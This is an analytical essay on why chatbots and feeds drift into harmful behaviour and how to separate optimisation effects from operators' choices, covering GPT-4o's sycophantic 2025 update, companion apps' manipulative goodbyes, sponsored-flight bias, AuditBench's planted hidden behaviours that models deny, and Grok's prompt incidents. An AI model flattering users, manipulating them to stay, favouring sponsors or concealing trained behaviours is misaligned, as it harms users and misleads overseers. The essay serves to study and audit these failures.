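The researchers often identified the cases in the last two rows from remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who write that they regret following advice will naturally rate it poorly, so the method partly guarantees the reversal. These users are also not necessarily the ones who had given similar conversations a thumbs-up, so the rows may not show people discovering that advice they liked has hurt them.

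The row on beliefs is more worrying because some users adopted conspiracy theories, acted on them by ending relationships or sending angry messages, and still gave good ratings. Waiting longer before asking for a rating won't help if the user never finds out that the belief is false. An operator would have to check the chatbot's claims against something other than the user's opinion.

Sharma and colleagues rightly treat their results with caution. Only some users leave ratings, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The high ratings could also reflect a wish to defer to someone else. People often let doctors and friends decide for them, and the researchers don't treat deference as harmful in itself. In most of the conversations they flagged, users had asked for the verdict or the script.

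Even if users favour disempowering replies, training doesn't have to amplify them. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to draw out such replies. A reward model that Anthropic had trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness was then used to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting from a larger set of replies made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common. They would be expected to become more common if thumbs-up ratings were the only reward. The reward model's other criteria may therefore have offset users' preferences, but not strongly enough to remove the behaviour.

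The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase sped up around the time Anthropic released new models, but it was gradual, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. Anthropic also reports that sycophancy has declined with each generation of its models. The trend is therefore poor evidence that training on approval was making Claude worse.

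### How A/B tests can shape a chatbot

Companies also shape chatbots by A/B testing updates and releasing the ones that improve the metrics. Return visits are an attractive metric because they are much easier to measure than whether an answer helped.

A company that releases an update only when return visits rise is optimising for return visits, even if every update has an innocent purpose. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, an attempt earns a reward of 1 or 0, and the system changes the model only after a 1. The company follows the same rule much more slowly. Its process also resembles natural selection, with engineers supplying the variations and users' habits determining which survive.

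Updates to a chatbot tend to have side effects, because an instruction added for one rare situation can change its answers to every other question. An update meant to improve help with spreadsheets might also make the chatbot more flattering, more likely to end with a question, or less willing to admit that it doesn't know. If any of these changes brings people back, the update passes a test of return visits, and the company may credit the spreadsheet help.

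Each test exerts very little pressure, however, because a decision to release or discard an update conveys at most one bit of information. Training on ratings, by contrast, can draw on millions of judgements.

Small effects can add up over many updates. Suppose each proposed update randomly makes a chatbot slightly more or less flattering, and the change in flattery has a correlation of only 0.2 with the change in return visits. The company releases every update that increases return visits, without checking for flattery. If both effects follow normal distributions and the tests are accurate, 56% of the released updates make the chatbot more flattering. But after the company has tested 100 updates, there is an 87% chance that the chatbot is more flattering than it was at the start.

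Real tests are noisier than this, and companies can check for flattery. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year. Five launch decisions could hardly have shaped the model's character from scratch, although OpenAI also tested many smaller changes. A/B testing is more dangerous when training has already pushed a model in the wrong direction and the company relies on the test to catch the problem.

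### ChatGPT in April 2025

This is roughly what happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In April 2025, OpenAI was preparing an update that changed how the model used memories of past conversations, gave it fresher data and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Existing reward signals already covered qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. OpenAI had reason to think the new signal would be useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong.

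Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the users' ratings probably made this worse.

Suppose the guitar student asks ChatGPT whether learning three chords in several months is decent progress. The main reward signal gives a frank reply 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while the signal from users' ratings gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the frank reply scores higher, at 0.64 to 0.58. At 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.62 to 0.61. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how engineers could make a model flatter people without any of them deciding that it should.

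OpenAI then ran its usual checks on the update. Its automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use.

OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them said this model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, but none of the checks used to decide on a launch measured it.

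OpenAI weighed good metrics against a few testers' unease and launched the update, starting the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finishing it the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that there was a problem with the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

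OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said that its A/B tests had lacked the right signals to catch the problem. The tests were a poor check because they largely repeated the measurement used in training, and a model trained to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well on a test that counts them. Facebook's survey had a better chance of revealing a mistake because it was a different measurement from the dismiss button used to optimise the feed.

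The thumbs-up signal can't have been the whole cause, because GPT-4o was sycophantic before the update. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with invented dilemmas used replies in which a November 2024 version of GPT-4o sided with the poster against the forum's judgement. OpenAI also hasn't published a comparison of the same update with and without the new signal, so its explanation of its own mistake remains plausible but unconfirmed.

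### The version called "HH"

The New York Times later investigated the same launch. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, one version of the update, labelled "HH", became the favourite in A/B tests because users came back more often. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. Management put engagement first and approved it anyway.

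The two accounts agree on the main events:

| Question | OpenAI's account | The New York Times investigation, as The Decoder summarises it |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the A/B test favour the update? | Users who tried it seemed to like it | Users returned more often |
| What did the testers say? | Some felt it was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy | The team responsible for tone warned that it was too sycophantic |
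| Why did OpenAI launch it? | Positive signals from users | Management gave priority to engagement |

The answers about the A/B test are compatible, because "patterns of use" could easily include return visits. The answers about the testers are much harder to reconcile. If the testers only had a vague feeling that something was wrong, OpenAI was relying on measurements that didn't show the problem. If they named sycophancy and advised against the launch, the managers knew about the risk and took it. In both cases, people at OpenAI chose to trust the measurements over their own staff's judgement. The testers' written comments would probably show which answer is right.

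The Decoder also reports that daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success for ChatGPT. If so, the company would have judged other changes by the same standard, and the A/B test that picked HH would not have been a one-off mistake.

The investigation identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases are a reason to take sycophancy seriously, but they can't show how much harm the April update did, because the update was available for less than a week and the version that replaced it also had sycophancy problems. A crisis during a conversation also doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it.

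### What OpenAI says it does now

In May 2025, a week after the launch, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its checks. It also said it would block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests looked good, and would give more weight to testers' judgement. This was a sensible response to the failure it had described, but whether it works depends on what managers do the next time testers are uneasy about a popular version.

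In August, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said that the company was working on ways to measure ChatGPT's long-term usefulness and had changed how it used feedback, but it didn't explain what had changed. ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for. It still treated return visits as a measure of success, and said it looked at whether people came back daily, weekly or monthly because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

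People return to useful tools, and return visits are probably a better guide than minutes spent, because a good answer can end a session quickly. But Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that told them they were right, so an operator can't tell from a rise in return visits whether a chatbot has become more useful or more flattering.

Pressure to increase use also continued. That October, according to The Decoder, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The company also offered a choice of personalities and a warmer tone, because users missed the friendliness of GPT-4o.

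Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that OpenAI had said GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less sycophantic. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, but many people protested, and within days it restored GPT-4o for paying users. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, some users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, an estimated 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day.

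These protests are better evidence of what users prefer than a thumbs-up mid-conversation. The protesters had a newer model available but kept using GPT-4o and campaigned for it. Some may have thought carefully about what they wanted from a chatbot and decided that it was warmth. Others may have grown attached to GPT-4o because it kept agreeing with them. To distinguish the two groups, OpenAI could have offered a model that was just as warm but more willing to disagree, and seen how many users switched.

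## How can the optimiser's drift be told apart from the operator's choice?

OpenAI's training and its decision to launch both seem to have contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025. How much each contributed matters because the remedies differ. Someone can delete an instruction that causes a behaviour, but deleting instructions will do nothing if the metric causes it. If managers know about the behaviour and like the results, they will probably undo any fix that lowers the numbers.

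### Where the operator decides

An operator can shape what its system does at five points:

- The metric: someone decides that the guitar feed should maximise viewing time.
- Weights and instructions: staff decide how much a reply counts in a ranking formula, or write a chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation.
- The interface: designers make the next video start by itself, or hide the clock.
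- The launch: managers look at the test results and release the new version or hold it back.
- Keeping it: the company learns what the system is doing and leaves it alone.

The optimiser settles the rest, such as which of ten thousand videos the student sees at ten to eleven.

Drift and choice can both be present in one behaviour. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models act as a travel company's booking assistant. The system prompt suggested giving priority to airlines that paid the company commission, but left the decision to the model. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much as the alternative, and 18 of the 23 models recommended it more than half the time. On average, they recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. The company in this experiment chose to favour its sponsors. But its instruction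 was about airlines and not about customers' wealth, so the models supplied the difference in treatment themselves. (It may even be the kinder way to follow the instruction.)

It is tempting to ask what percentage of a behaviour is the operator's doing, but there may be no such number. Suppose the student watches for 60 minutes a night on a feed with neither autoplay nor ranking by viewing time:

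| | Without autoplay | With autoplay |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ranking | 60 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Ranking by viewing time | 70 minutes | 100 minutes |

The two features together add 40 minutes. Removing only autoplay from the full version saves 30 minutes, and removing only the ranking saves 35. These savings sum to 65 minutes, more than the features add, because most of their effect depends on having both. Autoplay matters much more when the next video is hard to stop watching. Averaging over the two orders in which the company could have introduced the features assigns 22.5 minutes to the ranking and 17.5 to autoplay. That is a reasonable convention, but no fact about the student's evening makes it the correct split. Experiments can establish what would happen if the company changed something, which is usually what we need to know.

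### Does a system intend what it does?

We might separate drift from choice by asking who intended the behaviour, if a feed could have intentions. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, consider how a system might manipulate people without its designers meaning it to. They describe manipulation by whether training rewards the system for influencing people, whether the system intends the influence, whether people are unaware of it, and whether it harms them. A system intends a behaviour, on their definition, if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour serves some objective. They insist that attributing intent to a system doesn't absolve its designers, who remain responsible for making it safe.

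They also point out that manipulation can come from training data rather than from a metric or an instruction. Language models learn from human writing, including novels, in which characters often manipulate each other. A chatbot that acts hurt when someone says goodbye may have learned to do so from this writing.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define intention more precisely in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make that action just as good for the agent. Suppose Alice waters her plants so that they grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her, so she intends the growth.

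The definition separates the guitar feed's intended effects from its side-effects. In the example of the three evenings, opening with the feud produced 20 minutes of viewing, against 18 for lessons alone. Suppose the student were certain to become interested in the feud by the second evening whatever the feed did. The feed could then show a lesson first and get 6 + 9 + 9 = 24 minutes, so it would have no reason to open with the feud. By this definition, it therefore intended to create the interest. The student's tiredness the next morning is a side-effect, because even if it were guaranteed, a lesson at ten to eleven would still produce fewer minutes of viewing than the compilation of falling guitarists.

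Researchers can test what a system is pursuing without looking inside it, by fixing an outcome and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. Ward and colleagues apply this test to an agent that had learned to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still carried on to the end of the level. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, although it had looked like a coin collector during training.

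The test is less reliable with language models because changing the prompt changes more than one thing. GPT-4 translated bomb-making instructions from French, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the bomb. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had been translating in order to teach the user bomb-making. It seems much more likely that the extra sentence led GPT-4 to recognise the text as bomb-making instructions.

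A behavioural test can correctly show that a system intended an outcome without showing whether the operator chose it. In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, a system prompt gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". GPT-4 dropped hints about yellow fruit and stopped when the user said the word. By the behavioural test, GPT-4 intended the outcome, and so did whoever wrote the prompt. But GPT-4 would have dropped the same hints if it had learned the goal from a metric.

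Ward and colleagues' definition of intent also applies to people, but it leaves out harm that someone foresees without intending. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. By their definition, he doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. An operator is in Bob's position if it knows that optimising its metric keeps people up at night and carries on because doing so makes money. Asking only what the operator intended would excuse it too easily, so we also have to ask what it knew and what it kept in place.

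### Four tests

No established standard exists for separating drift from choice. The four tests below combine methods that engineers, researchers and journalists have mostly used separately.

- Removal: delete the operator's instructions and rerun the same model. If the behaviour stops, it depended on the instructions.
- Retraining: train copies of the model from the same starting point and change only the objective. If the behaviour appears under one objective and not the other, the objective produced it.
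- Comparison: find operators that optimise the same metric but want different things, such as a company and a charity. If both systems misbehave in the same way, the metric is the likelier explanation.
- The record: read what the operator specified, what its staff knew and when they knew it, and what the operator kept.

Each can go wrong in both directions:

| Test | It can wrongly blame the operator if | It can wrongly clear the operator if | Who can run it |
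|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | a harmless instruction set off the behaviour by accident | the operator trained the behaviour into the model | the operator, or anyone with the model and the full instructions |
| Retraining | the behaviour appears under every objective because the model learned it from human writing | the operator knew what the objective would produce | the model's developer, or researchers using an open model as a stand-in |
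| Comparison | the operators also differ in their models or their users | the operators want the same thing, or copy each other | anyone who can use the products |
| The record | hindsight picks out one warning among hundreds | staff avoided writing things down, or nobody looked for the harm | staff, courts, regulators and readers of leaked documents |

A prompt could realistically trigger behaviour that the operator didn't intend. *AISPA* (2026) describes an audit of the system prompts of real products, in which expert reviewers set aside 29 passages from 15 products as risky but not clearly wrong. One prompt presented the chatbot as a "friend" and "good listener". If that chatbot pleaded with users not to leave, deleting the passage might well stop it. But the company may only have wanted the chatbot to sound less formal, and the reviewers treat many such passages as trade-offs between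 usability and safety.

The opposite error, mistaking a deliberate behaviour for drift, is easy to produce because such a behaviour can survive the removal of every instruction. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained hidden behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion into copies of an open model. The behaviours remained even when the system prompt gave each copy only a fictional name and maker. Someone who saw only that prompt would wrongly conclude that nobody had asked for them.

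Retraining also needs several runs of each version, because two runs on the same objective can differ by chance. It needs a control trained on material chosen without regard to the metric, which El and Zou's experiment on sales pitches lacked. This is expensive for a large model, and it may be impossible for the many operators who use a model that another company trained. According to *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, more than 10,000 websites run chatbots from outside suppliers. A shop using one of these chatbots can easily delete its own instructions, but it can't change what the developer trained the model to do.

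### Two chatbots that won't say goodbye

Suppose two companies sell chatbots for guitar practice, called Capo and Plectrum. When a student says it's time for bed, both chatbots often reply that they have noticed something about the student's playing and ask whether the student wants to hear it first. Capo's system prompt includes an instruction to give users a reason to stay when they say goodbye. Plectrum's prompt includes only an instruction to give friendly help with the guitar, but its maker trained it by rewarding conversations after which users came back the next day.

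An engineer with access to both companies might find this (the numbers are invented):

| Version of the chatbot | Capo: goodbyes met with a reason to stay | Plectrum: goodbyes met with a reason to stay |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 40% | 40% |
| Same model without the operator's instructions | 3% | 38% |
| Same instructions on a model never trained on return visits | 40% | 4% |

Capo's behaviour comes from its prompt and Plectrum's from its training. The student, who sees only the top row, can't tell them apart.

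The companies' history could complicate both answers. Capo's maker might have tried fifty prompts on random groups of users and kept the one that brought the most people back. Perhaps an engineer had asked a language model for the variations, and nobody read the winning one closely. Removing the instruction would still correctly identify it as the cause, but an optimiser would have selected it, and the company may have had no more idea of its effect than Plectrum's maker had.

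Plectrum's maker might get complaints in March, test a version that lets people go to bed, see return visits fall, and keep the old version. The maker would then have chosen the behaviour, but the numbers in the table would be the same. Rerunning and retraining a model can't detect a decision to leave it unchanged, so someone would have to read the emails from March to find out.

Real chatbots do this too. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Each came after a short conversation in which GPT-4o played the user. Two of the researchers then judged whether the app's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty for leaving or hinting at something they would miss:

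| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Such replies keep people in the conversation longer. In an experiment with 1,161 people and a chatbot built for the study, those who got a plain farewell sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. Those whose chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them before they left sent 3.60 and stayed for 98 seconds. They seemed to stay out of curiosity, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. In a later study, people who read an exchange with that reply were no more inclined to give up the app than people who read a neutral one.

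Training a system on retention would therefore tend to reinforce the trick, and the operator might never see a problem in its figures. But a product manager who wanted longer conversations would have an equally good reason to write the trick into the prompt, so the fact that it increases retention doesn't show whether it came from training or from the operator.

De Freitas and colleagues chose Flourish as a contrast. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a declared social purpose, and at the time it had no adverts or paid extras. The researchers take its clean result (none in 200, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%) as support for the idea that a company's aims in designing an app affect how the app behaves. This is plausible, and the result does show that a companion app need not pressure users to stay. But it is a weak comparison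 of operators, because nothing indicates that Flourish optimised the same metric as the others. The apps also differed in what users were talking to. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will presumably object when a user leaves.

Chai openly optimised for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), by the company's own researchers, describes training a reward model on signals from users' behaviour and using it to reject replies that were likely to score badly. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70% and retention by more than 30%. Yet two years after the paper, as the table shows, Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative goodbyes among the five apps that charge for extras. This is weak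 evidence against the idea that training for engagement always makes chatbots clingy, since Chai may have changed its system in between and the other four may have optimised harder.

### What an outsider can find out

An outsider can measure how often a product misbehaves, with whom, and whether its rivals do the same. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models with 660 prompts designed to draw out "dark patterns", design tricks that steer people against their own intentions. Three of the 14 also judged the replies. On prompts about user retention, the models fostered a false sense of friendship 77% of the time on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. On prompts about brands, GPT-4 favoured its own maker 64% of the time, compared with 1% for Mistral 7B.

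DarkBench detects manipulative replies well, but it can't trace their source. Its results therefore don't establish Kran and colleagues' conclusion that companies explicitly designed some of these models to favour their own products. A model could rate its maker highly because the company trained it to, because raters liked confident answers, or because the text it learned from often praised a famous product. Kran and colleagues also found that models from the same company behaved alike, and suggest that this may reflect the company's values, but they acknowledge that such models also share training data and methods. The prompts were adversarial, so the rates don't describe ordinary use, and the researchers had no access to the private system prompts of the finished products.

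Newer auditing work is better at finding hidden behaviours, but not at identifying where they came from. AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours that the model usually denies when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, ten guesses at what was wrong with each model. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary chat and 58.0% using a tool that made the model continue many different pieces of text. Tools for examining the model's internal workings generally helped less, so lacking access to them is less of a handicap than it might seem. Flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion were among the easier behaviours to find, because they show up in normal conversation.

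But Sheshadri and colleagues planted all of these behaviours. The benchmark contains no model that became flattering by accident, so it can't test whether an auditor could tell accidental flattery from the planted kind. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* has a similar limit. It treats auditing as a classification problem, in which the auditor decides from a chatbot's replies whether its operator has given it a hidden goal, and tests this on 15 models. That addresses Capo's case, but Plectrum's customers fare no better even though its instructions contain no hidden goal to find.

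Users can try their own instructions. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models and found that a request of about thirty tokens (words or parts of words) removed the bias towards sponsors in all of them, except when the sponsored product would harm the customer. This helps shoppers more than auditors. A user's request can override either an operator's suggestion or a habit from training, so its success doesn't reveal which one caused the bias.

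Comparing models gives a better clue if the auditor controls the instructions. Given the same prompt by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the expensive flight 28% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 83%, so the difference comes from the models. When an operator uses the more compliant model, neither the operator, which wrote the prompt, nor the model's developer can attribute the result entirely to the other.

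Outsiders usually can't get the full instructions, the training objective, the company's own test results, or the messages in which people discussed them. Carroll and colleagues observe that companies rarely allow research that might embarrass them. Most of what we know about operators' choices comes from leaks and apologies. X's published ranking weights are a partial exception, since anyone can now check how much a reply counts.

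### Facebook and the angry face

Documents that the former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 give an unusually full record of Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Facebook said that ranking by "meaningful social interactions" would improve well-being, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told users to expect time spent on the site to fall. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in the documents. Comments, likes and reshares had been falling throughout 2017, and the company feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook.

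The two motives didn't necessarily conflict. In an internal training video, an employee spoke of an ethical duty to users and added that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. This sounds like a sincere argument that the right metric would serve everyone, and it makes the launch look more like a mistaken bet than a plan to make people angry.

The weights, however, were entirely people's work. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that staff had little more than a month to set them. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, and studied how extra likes and comments affected how much people later posted. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment, message or reshare 30. The total was multiplied by 0.3 if the people involved were strangers. The research on likes and comments measured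 what gets people to post more, which was the company's problem, rather than what they are glad to have read. The surveys had also found that many users cared little about having their posts reshared.

Emoji reactions, including the angry face, had been worth five likes since 2017. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, explain that Facebook often put high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. Together, the accounts give this history:

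| Year | What people at Facebook knew | What Facebook did about angry reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A member of staff warned that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait | Made every reaction worth five likes |
| 2018 | A memo found that links with more negative comments got more clicks | Cut every reaction to four likes |
| 2019 | Data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic material | Began demoting posts with unusually angry reactions, but rejected a worldwide cut in the weight |
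| 2020 | Research found that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts | Cut every reaction to 1.5 likes, then the angry one to zero |

Changing a weight changes the objective, so the final cut works as a rough retraining test. Afterwards, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook didn't change. The weight had evidently caused some of the harm. The test doesn't isolate the weight's effect, though, because Facebook adjusted other signals in the same round. It raised the weights of "love" and "sad" to the value of two likes and stopped counting one-character comments.

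Milli and colleagues' audit found that Twitter's engagement ranking also favoured angry political posts, which suggests that the problem wasn't peculiar to Facebook's formula or its managers. But both companies relied on advertising revenue, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the metric from those of the aims behind it.

Some of what happened was plainly drift. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that ranking scores had no upper limit. A typical post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. When Facebook halved one of these scores to push the post down the feed, the post stayed at the top. Nobody wanted this safety measure to fail on the most viral posts. Political parties drifted too, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the new ranking had shifted their posts from half negative to 80% negative.

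By 2019, though, the record supports describing the weight as the company's choice. Staff had told the company what the weight was doing and proposed an easy remedy, but it waited more than a year to act. Some of the reasons had nothing to do with engagement. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", another thought that angry posts might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes, and the managers who rejected the change were wary of treating some emotions as worth less than others. These are respectable arguments, and it would be unfair to attribute the delay to greed alone. Metz reports that before Facebook finally settled on zero instead of 0.5, it consulted its communications staff about which figure would be easier to defend in public.

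In a related case, the trade-off was explicit. The ranking also boosted posts that people were expected to share and discuss further down a chain of reshares. Facebook removed this boost for civic and health topics in spring 2020, after tests showed that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further. According to a memo she wrote that April, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." MSI, short for meaningful social interactions, was the metric.

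In Ward and colleagues' terms, Facebook probably never intended the anger, because it stopped rewarding angry reactions when it learned that doing so would not reduce activity. But from 2019 it knew that its optimisation was producing anger, so the anger can be called an unforeseen side-effect for much of 2018 but not for 2020.

Leaked documents are a biased sample. Haugen chose what to copy, and people write memos about problems more often than about things that are going well. In a company of that size, somebody will have warned about almost anything, and the 2017 warning was only one employee's suspicion, which a colleague agreed was possible. The confirmed findings of 2019 are much stronger evidence that the company knew.

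### Grok and the edited instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. IT-Online quotes xAI as saying that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed the company's review process, and that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an episode in February.

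This looks like the easiest kind of case. xAI's chatbot suddenly began raising one topic, South African politics, in unrelated conversations, and it stopped once xAI reversed an edit to its prompt. Drift under a metric would normally build up over weeks of training or testing, and it's hard to see what metric would reward this behaviour. The effect of reversing the edit therefore points firmly to an instruction, but it doesn't show whose choice the instruction was. If one employee acted alone, the company's fault was a weak review process, and if a manager had asked for the edit, the fault was of another kind. The prompt would have been the same in either case, and the public has only xAI's account of how it was changed.

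The account also didn't cover everything Grok had said. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people were killed in the Holocaust, and that xAI didn't clarify whether the same edit was responsible.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts so that people could review every change. In July it had a worse failure, when Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This time, according to the statement in The Post Millennial (2025), an update late on 7 July had unexpectedly brought a set of outdated instructions back into use. They came in through what xAI called an upstream code path, which is to say that other software was feeding Grok instructions. So a reader who checks a published prompt may not be seeing everything the model receives.

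KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the update was active for 16 hours, that it made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by X users, and that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Removing the instructions can't establish the last claim. If the behaviour stops when they are removed, that shows only that they were necessary for it. To show that the model had nothing to do with it, xAI would have to give the same instructions and posts to other models and find that they praised Hitler too. It would be surprising if they all did, given how differently models responded to a mild suggestion about airlines.

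Later that month xAI described a behaviour that no such instruction had caused. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation of why its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. When asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, noted that xAI had made it, and searched for what xAI or Musk had said to match them. Removing instructions would not have helped, and xAI instead added one that told Grok to rely on independent analysis.

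Grok 4's searches may have come from something in its training or from a reasonable guess about what its owner would like. xAI's published change to the prompt doesn't show which, but it does show when the company knew about the searches. If xAI had read the same transcripts and left the prompt alone, Grok's deference to Musk would have become the company's decision too.

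## How have courts and regulators divided responsibility?

A judge who has to decide whether a company must pay doesn't need to work out how much of a harm came from its ranking model and how much from its managers. For most of the claims against Meta, YouTube and TikTok in 2026, it was enough that the company knew about a harm and carried on, that a careful company would have known, or that nobody there had properly checked. The legal standards differ in how much they require:

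| Legal standard | Case in 2026 | What the operator must have intended or known |
|---|---|---|
| Malice, under California law | Los Angeles, against Meta and YouTube | It meant to injure someone, or knowingly disregarded people's safety |
| Public nuisance, under New Mexico's statute | New Mexico, against Meta | It knowingly created or maintained something that harms the public |
| Negligence | Los Angeles, against Meta and YouTube | Nothing, if a reasonably careful company would have seen the danger and acted |
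| Public nuisance, under common law (law built up by judges) | New Mexico, against Meta | Nothing, if it interfered unreasonably with a public right |
| Systemic risk, under the EU's Digital Services Act | European Commission, against TikTok and Meta | Nothing, if it failed to assess or reduce the risk |

If the guitar feed's operator has never looked at what its users do after eleven, it would probably not lose under the two standards that depend on knowledge, but it could still lose under the other three. Once an analyst has written a memo about late viewing, the operator could lose under any of the five.

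### Negligence and malice in Los Angeles

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their platforms negligently, in a case brought by a young woman. The jury separately found malice, and the award totalled $6 million. In June the court refused to overturn the verdict.

A company can design a product negligently without intending the harm, so harm that results from drift can still count as negligent design. A jury can find that a company designed a ladder negligently even though nobody there wanted people to fall off it. Similarly, a company can be negligent if it builds a feed to maximise viewing time and takes too little care over what the feed then learns to do.

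Malice is a more serious finding, but it doesn't require a wish to hurt anyone either. Under California's Civil Code, malice also includes "despicable" conduct in conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety. By that standard Bob, whose garage fire destroyed Alice's car, could have acted with malice even though he didn't intend the damage in Ward and colleagues' sense. The jury could therefore have found malice by deciding that the companies knew of a danger and went ahead. Jurors don't publish their reasoning, so the verdict is poor evidence about what the ranking contributed.

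### A factory and its smoke

In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury first decided whether the company had misled young people about the risks of its platforms, according to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). In March the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer law and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

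To count the violations, jurors had to decide how many people under 18 had used the platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or wouldn't have used it if they had been. This is close to a question about reflective preferences, since it concerns what teenagers would have chosen with better information. But the jurors estimated the number themselves, as the round figure suggests.

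Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, then ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance. Meta's lawyers had compared the company to a polluting factory. They argued that a court could order a factory to stop its emissions and repair the harm, but could not close it or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating Meta's platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its product, and psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation as the pollution.

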